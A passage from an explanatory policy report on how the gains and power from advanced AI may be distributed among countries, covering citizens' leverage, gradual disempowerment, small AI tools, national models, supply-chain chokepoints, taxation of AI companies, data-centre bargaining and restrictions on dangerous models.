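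Persuasion could get cheaper in the same way. A government that runs or regulates the chatbots its citizens consult can influence millions of private conversations, whereas a state newspaper prints the same article for everybody. Opposition groups can also use AI, for instance to translate leaflets or search leaked documents, and open-weight models would make it hard for a government to stop them. The studies of oil states don't address which side would gain more from AI.

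### Whose citizens would keep their leverage

Leicht thinks the people who worry most about AI are among the best protected from it. Americans elect the government that could tax the leading AI companies, take them over or forbid some kinds of automation. Politicians and companies both want to avoid drastic measures, so they have reason to calm voters with milder policies first. Citizens of the 193 countries without a frontier company elect governments without that power over the developers. When the American export order cut off Fable 5, British hospitals lost access, and British voters had no say in the decision.

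Leicht worries most about countries such as France and Japan, which are rich but don't lead in AI. He expects them to stay comfortable, and even keep growing, while the countries that lead in AI grow much faster and stop needing their exports. He calls this the permanent periphery. People there would live well by today's standards but have hardly any say in how the world changed.

Tadepalli worries more about citizens' own governments than about foreign ones. He is fairly confident that the United States will redistribute enough of the gains, and thinks democratic norms in rich countries are too strong for governments to neglect or repress their people because of AI. He is much less confident about developing countries, particularly the poorest. When poor countries grew by making clothes, factories needed so many workers that wages spread the income without help from the state. If growth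 comes from machines, a government has to share the proceeds deliberately. Tadepalli fears that some governments that no longer need their people will let them become destitute.

France would be badly placed according to Leicht and fairly safe according to Tadepalli. Both could be right, because Leicht asks whether a country can influence AI companies, while Tadepalli asks whether its government will look after people. A French government might want to compensate workers replaced by AI but be unable to tax the profits, as Korinek and Stiglitz warned. A dictatorship with its own AI companies would have the money to compensate people but little reason to do so.

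Caselli and Tesei's results fit Tadepalli's confidence in established democracies. They also suggest that the danger is greatest in moderately authoritarian countries, where rulers still have freedoms to take away. Ross's finding that new oil did more harm in poor countries supports Tadepalli's other claim, but low wages may protect the poorest countries for a while. In Malawi, where workers cost far less than the robots that could replace them, the government will need its people for longer than most governments will. Middle-income countries with weak courts and higher wages could face the danger sooner.

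Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that strong democracies are safe either. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) they argue that voting is only part of what makes institutions serve people. Governments also depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies depend on them as workers and customers, and culture depends on them to create and share it. If AI gradually takes over these roles, each institution needs people less and can drift away from what they want, even without a coup or an AI rebellion. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could gain a larger share of income and spend some of it on lobbying for laws that favour further automation. Elections might continue, but voters would find it harder to understand or change what the government does.

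Pensioners are a good reason to doubt this theoretical argument. Few of them work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because they vote in great numbers. Votes might also protect people whose work AI replaces. But pensioners have a claim from decades of work, and their working relatives expect to retire one day. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which most people were economically unnecessary. Kuwait is a partial comparison, since its government supports citizens generously from oil revenue and most Kuwaitis who work have government jobs. It also had an elected parliament until the emir suspended it in 2024. But its ruling family was in power long before the country had oil, so it is hard to tell how much oil money has shaped its politics.

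## What governments can do, and what they disagree about

Only the American and Chinese governments can tax or shut down a leading AI company. Other governments can influence only how their people use AI, what their firms sell to the AI sector, and who owns the machines that run on AI. Advisers disagree about where to spend scarce money, mainly because they disagree about how much better the best models will be than the cheap ones.

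### Small tools for local problems

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI, adapt it to local conditions and leave the frontier until much later. Adapting often means "small AI", tools that do one narrow job and work with basic phones, weak networks and unreliable power. In Ghana, a program called Rori teaches mathematics by text message. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than government farm advisers. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers up to $560 each.

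This strategy lets people who hardly appear in the usage records gain from AI by using it. It also costs little, and history supports its emphasis on adaptation, since Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training lost their lead. The Bank adds two newer examples. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

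The evidence that such tools work at scale is weaker. Most of these successes are separate projects, and more than half of the government agencies that the Bank surveyed in poorer countries had no way of evaluating how their AI performed. Only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. Small tools also don't remove the need for electricity and internet connections. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center and AI Investment Landscape in EMDEs*, another World Bank Group publication, call infrastructure "the critical foundation" for taking part in the AI economy. A text-message tutor can work in a country without good internet access, but a firm that wants AI to run its whole ordering system will need better infrastructure.

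The Bank recommends that governments limit dependence on any one foreign supplier by buying from several countries and making sure each part can be replaced without rebuilding the rest. It points to the instant-payment networks of India and Brazil, which many banks and apps can join.

### Buying access

Leicht writes mainly for middle powers, countries such as France and Japan that have advanced industries but no leading AI company. He wants them to secure access to American frontier models and adopt them quickly rather than build substitutes. A country could offer sites, electricity or money for American-owned data centres and receive guaranteed access to the models in return. Leicht thinks the US government would hesitate to break such a deal, because American companies would lose computers they had already paid for. Leicht and Ball (2026) also argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle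 powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

Here too, the gains spread mainly through the use of AI, with some coming from local purchases for the data centres. Leicht supports his case with the history of protection. Latin American countries that tried to shield their economies in the 1970s soon failed, while Taiwan and South Korea did so only briefly and returned to world markets when they were growing faster than everyone else. He doubts that ageing European countries could repeat the East Asian success. The comparison is loose, since requiring ministries to buy domestic AI is much milder than closing an economy. Leicht expects the requirement to spread, because firms stuck with worse AI would lose customers and demand protection too. That is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen yet.

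The host's hold over a data centre would also weaken with time. Operators replace their servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. A government that seized a data centre would keep the building and some ageing chips, but it couldn't make anyone supply the next model. Leverage also wouldn't help if Washington was not thinking about its allies. Leicht himself believes that the June export order was aimed at a domestic problem and cut off the rest of the world as "mere collateral damage" (Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*).

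Few poor countries could offer such a deal. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1.00 to produce in Texas and $0.85 in a country with very cheap power. If higher interest rates there add $0.08, and foreign buyers want a $0.10 discount because they don't trust the courts, the country loses its advantage over Texas. Lokshin concludes that such countries need credible contracts, stable rules and access to finance more than cheaper electricity.

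Fast adoption would also put some people out of work. Leicht admires Denmark, where employers can dismiss workers easily but the state pays high temporary benefits and retrains them. Using illustrative numbers, he told the interviewer Tom Reed that a country that froze its labour market might hold unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two and then see it reach 15 percent when its firms failed. The Costa Rican evidence that workers gained more where they could leave for other jobs supports part of his case, but Danish benefits require a state that can afford them.

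### Building national models

The June order strengthened the opposite case, that countries should have their own models. Developers outside the United States quickly saw an opportunity. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on an open Chinese model, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls".

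Leicht concedes to Reed that middle powers can be certain they won't be cut off only if they have a frontier model of their own. He estimates that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. They could afford it, but he expects they won't build one. The project would need around 3 million advanced American chips, and probably American coding tools at the start, so Washington could block it. Finance ministries would also have to borrow for a venture with no obvious customers.

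In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the public money at up to €10 billion, which should attract at least €20 billion from investors. The total is about $35 billion, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. If three-quarters of the European money went on imported equipment, as Furman assumes for American data centres, €22.5 billion would leave Europe.

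The gigafactories could still open the knowledge channel by giving European researchers and start-ups somewhere to train and adapt models. Earlier experience isn't encouraging. According to *Sovereign Compute*, a post in the newsletter Ciphertalk, France put €150 million into a national cloud service from 2009. The two companies it backed earned €8 million between them, and the state had closed the project by 2020. South Korea has done better with modest resources. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes eight from Korea, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, though the Korean models are weaker than the best from either country.

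Brookings proposes a compromise it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as computing and large training runs, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the software. Even then they would depend on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Simon Grimm co-wrote, rejects the premise, arguing that Americans have no more control over AI models than they already have over office software, and that industrial policy won't fix Europe's problems.

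Downloading someone else's model is a cheaper form of independence. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, points out that anyone can adapt Moonshot's open Kimi models to any language. Suppose a hospital group would lose $50,000 a day without its hosted model. A 19-day cut-off, as long as Fable 5's, would cost it $950,000. If the group could prevent that whole loss by keeping a tested open model ready for $100,000 a year, the backup would be worth the money whenever the chance of such a cut-off was above about 11 percent a year. A national frontier model would be far more expensive insurance, and makes sense only if open models fall well behind.

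### Chokepoints and four futures

Sam Winter-Levy and his co-authors sort strategies by two variables, the speed of progress and the frontier premium, which is how far open models fall behind. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | "Adopt for Advantage" | "Tiered Access" |
| **Faster progress** | "Transform or Die" | "Chokepoint World" |

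When the premium is small, everyone can get good models, so whether a country gains or loses depends mainly on how well it uses them. The World Bank's advice fits this case best. When the premium is large, access becomes the main problem. In Chokepoint World, one company or a few develop systems that nobody can easily copy, and the US government restricts them. For office work, late 2026 looks most like Transform or Die, because progress is fast and open models trail by about four months. For hacking tools, it already looks more like the large-premium scenarios.

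Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of these worlds. A country holds one when AI companies depend on it for something they cannot easily buy elsewhere. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, South Korea has specialised memory, and Taiwan has the chip factories. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain.

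Countries that control chokepoints in the AI supply chain can gain from AI through sales, and the recent growth of Taiwan and South Korea shows how much money those sales can bring in. Chokepoints also give countries leverage. China extended its export controls on rare earths twice in 2025, and the second round covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*.

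But Taiwan bet on chips in the early 1980s, and such arguments rarely mention governments whose bets on chips failed. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, points out that a threat to cut off supply may also work only once, because customers then look for other suppliers. Brookings warns middle powers against presenting their suppliers as weapons, because doing so could provoke Washington. The research group Forethought suggests that middle powers use the United States' need for allies to stay ahead of China as leverage. That would help Malawi little, since it has neither a chokepoint nor a place in the rivalry.

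### Owning the machines

Latham-Proença, whose lag model predicts a long delay for the poorest countries, thinks these countries should try to own as many productive machines as possible. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (published as Proenca 2026), he explains why this would be hard. Exports have traditionally earned poor countries the foreign currency to buy equipment, exposed their firms to demanding customers and given them a larger market. If robots in rich countries make shirts more cheaply, poor countries would find it harder to gain these benefits. Investors would also move their money to rich countries, as in the International Monetary Fund model, and loans to poor countries would become more expensive.

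He therefore wants governments to study and remove the obstacles that stop individual firms from investing. More machines would raise incomes, which would pay for more machines. He rejects a national fund that buys shares in leading AI companies, because the shares could earn a good return but would not create jobs or training at home. Locally owned machines would keep profits in the country, increase local spending and give workers a chance to learn.

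This advice is hard to time. At the prices in Coefficient Giving's example, a robot in Lilongwe would cost $48,000 a year more than the worker it replaced, so a government that subsidised robots now would mostly waste its money. The advice makes sense only for machines that are already profitable at local wages, together with training for the people who will run them. Proenca takes transformative AI as given and does not predict when it will arrive.

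Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, doubts that many governments can afford large AI subsidies, because they already owe too much and often don't measure what such policies cost. Improving governance so that businesses can use AI productively would be cheaper. Moody's, the credit rating agency, has a similar worry about governments in general, whose spending and debts could come before AI's gains (Bove 2026, *Before AI gains materialize*). Some of these costs are easy to miss because they are uncollected taxes, which don't appear as spending. India, for example, has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators.

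### Taxing AI where companies make it and where people use it

The United States has more options. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested to Axios in 2025 that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. The government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. It could also own shares in AI companies, as it has owned about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel since August 2025.

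These methods collect very different amounts from the same company. The table shows how much the government would get by using each method alone on a hypothetical AI company with revenue of $100 billion a year. The government's stake is a tenth of the shares, and the company pays out all its after-tax profit unless it reinvests.

| The company's situation | 3% tax on revenue | 21% tax on profit | 10% public stake |
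|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition, $5 billion profit | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Weak competition, $50 billion profit | $3.0 billion | $10.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Weak competition, all profit spent on servers | $3.0 billion | Nothing until later | No cash, but a tenth of a larger company |

A profit tax collects most when the company earns rent, which is when the public has the strongest claim. It fails when the company can deduct the full cost of new servers immediately, as American law now allows. A revenue tax is harder to avoid, but the company can pass it on to customers, and it takes 60 percent of the profit of the company that faces strong competition. A fixed tax on each token would be worse still. If a million tokens cost $30 and the price for the same quality fell by 97 percent a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey measured, a tax of $3 per million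 tokens would go from 10 percent of the price to more than 300 percent in one year.

Government ownership of shares in AI companies would avoid the problem of delayed tax, but the government would profit whenever the companies did. It would have less reason to enforce competition or safety rules, and it would gain the kind of income that helped autocrats in oil states. A fund that paid every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund does, would leave politicians with less of the money to control, but it would not restore the bargaining power citizens had as workers.

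Countries that only buy AI have few ways to tax its makers. Canada dropped a tax on foreign digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Leicht told Reed that middle powers should pay for the transition through ordinary corporate income tax, rather than token taxes or shares. This would tax the firms that gain from using AI. The accounting firm in Accra saves $3,000 a year, so a 25 percent profit tax would bring Ghana $750. If the AI company raised its price until the firm saved only $100, Ghana would collect $25. A country's tax revenue from AI therefore depends on competition among suppliers it does not regulate.

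### Making companies share

Governments of countries with frontier AI companies can act on competition directly. The Bell decree of 1956 suggests that compulsory licensing can spread a technology quickly, and American courts still use similar remedies. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors.

A similar order for AI would have to cover model weights and training methods as well as patents, and might give the company less reason to train the next model. A milder rule would require companies to sell access to everyone on equal terms. It could ban them from selling rivals a secretly weakened version, as Anthropic briefly did to AI developers. The Bell case supports the milder rule too, since free patents did little for telephone makers who were shut out of Bell's network.

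Neither remedy fits all models equally well. Equal access could do a great deal of harm if the model can break into computers, but would do little if it only writes contracts. A competition authority would therefore need advice from security officials, who often want access restricted.

### Bargaining over data centres

States and poorer countries often compete for data centres with tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because developers care more about speed. They model the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States over 12 years, with a total value of about $10 billion.

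| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year later | $550 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on | $172 million |

A year's delay loses the developer much less than the roughly $2.4 billion the centre could earn in a year at full capacity, because most of that revenue arrives later instead of disappearing. The loss is still larger than the typical tax break. If a government could approve a project a year sooner and asked for $200 million towards the grid and local training, the developer would still be $350 million better off, and the government would not give up any tax.

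Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend bargains of this kind, with fast approval for developers that use clean power, invest in the grid or commit to paying tax. This would spread the gains through taxes as well as purchases, and it requires little beyond good administration. But speed is hard to deliver, and the researchers estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, partly because the German grid is congested. These estimates rely on public data and current computing prices, and a country's speed advantage would shrink if every country got faster.

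The US federal government is making such bargains harder. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has ordered agencies to weaken environmental and permitting rules for data centres, while trying to block state and local regulation of AI. Faster permits give developers the valuable part of the deal without requiring anything in return. States would still decide whether to end a data centre's tax breaks.

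### Restricting strong models or spreading them

Nearly all these strategies depend on a country being able to get good models, but a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for thieves. Restricting its release gives defenders time to fix them, but also keeps everyone else from using the model.

Suppose that releasing a new model immediately would let criminals do $9 billion of damage, and that waiting three months while selected defenders fix their software would cut this to $3 billion. Ordinary users would lose $1 billion for each month of waiting. The delay is worthwhile because it saves $6 billion and costs $3 billion. Now suppose that criminals can already do $4 billion of the avoidable damage with an open model. The delay then saves only $2 billion, which is less than it costs. When the frontier premium is small, users lose less from a restriction because they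 have good alternatives, but the restriction also prevents less damage because attackers have those alternatives too.

The totals also don't show who gains. Defenders outside the selected group wait as long as everyone else and are no safer afterwards. If governments want restrictions to protect people outside the leading countries, they have to include foreign defenders early.

The conflict hardly arises for much of what poorer countries need, because software that tutors students in mathematics or advises farmers on crops can run on year-old models that are already public. It is sharpest over network defence, and could become as sharp over biological research and industrial design, where having the best model may matter more and the same ability may do more harm. Companies can reduce the conflict by selling the general model and withholding particular abilities, as Anthropic tried to do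 with Fable 5. That works only while the company runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

Even people who want AI to spread therefore disagree about open weights. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Reed's podcast, that Washington would resist allies publishing a model close to the frontier because terrorists and hostile states could use it, and because American companies would have only about four months to sell their best models before a free one undercut them. The security concern may be sincere, but it also protects the companies' profits, which makes it harder for other countries to trust.

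### How the parties line up

The leading companies and governments agree on little beyond wanting to keep control of what they make.

| | Wants to spread | Wants to limit or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | Paid use of their models | Copying, and long government restrictions on sales |
| Washington | American technology among its partners | Foreign use of models it considers dangerous, and China's influence |
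| Beijing | Chinese open models and its own AI organisation | Loss of technology, talent and strategic materials |
| Middle powers | Assured access and some capacity of their own | Dependence on one supplier |
| Poorer countries | Affordable tools that suit local needs | Dependence, and losing jobs or data without a return |

Washington's main partnership is Pax Silica, a group with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Brookings cites a draft American letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would prevent such dual membership by barring partners from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter. Its wording is broad enough to cover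 a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea to build shared models.

Beijing's record on openness is also mixed. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, which suits countries that want independence from American suppliers. But according to the Portulans Institute, the authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, in January 2026 because they did not want its technology and staff to leave.

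In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China talked mostly about control. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. Voice of America reports that the US Treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement. Such promises could lower the danger of war or accident, but they would not give a third country access to a model. A deal between the two leaders to restrict the strongest systems would leave everyone else with less choice.

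Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it as G20 president in 2027. Only the part on beneficial use deals with who gains from AI. The other parts would help countries that only buy AI if governments shared what they learned about dangerous models, but most of the obligations would fall on the few countries that make the models.

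The Stanford memo finds that debates about AI sovereignty in poorer states rarely concern shared catastrophes, and that many foreign governments took the June order as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch". The memo discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety. It identifies three large obstacles: many governments do not trust American promises, countries with nothing Washington needs have little to bargain with, and safety commitments matter little to governments whose first concern is economic development.

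The World Bank also finds that developing countries are underrepresented in AI initiatives outside the United Nations. Vashistha (2026) makes the same complaint about how the United States and China build, test and govern AI in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. The G20 includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, but no individual low-income country. If Britain wants those countries to accept checks on the strongest models, it will probably have to offer them something they have asked for, such as early help for their network defenders or a promise that suppliers won't cut off hospitals without notice.
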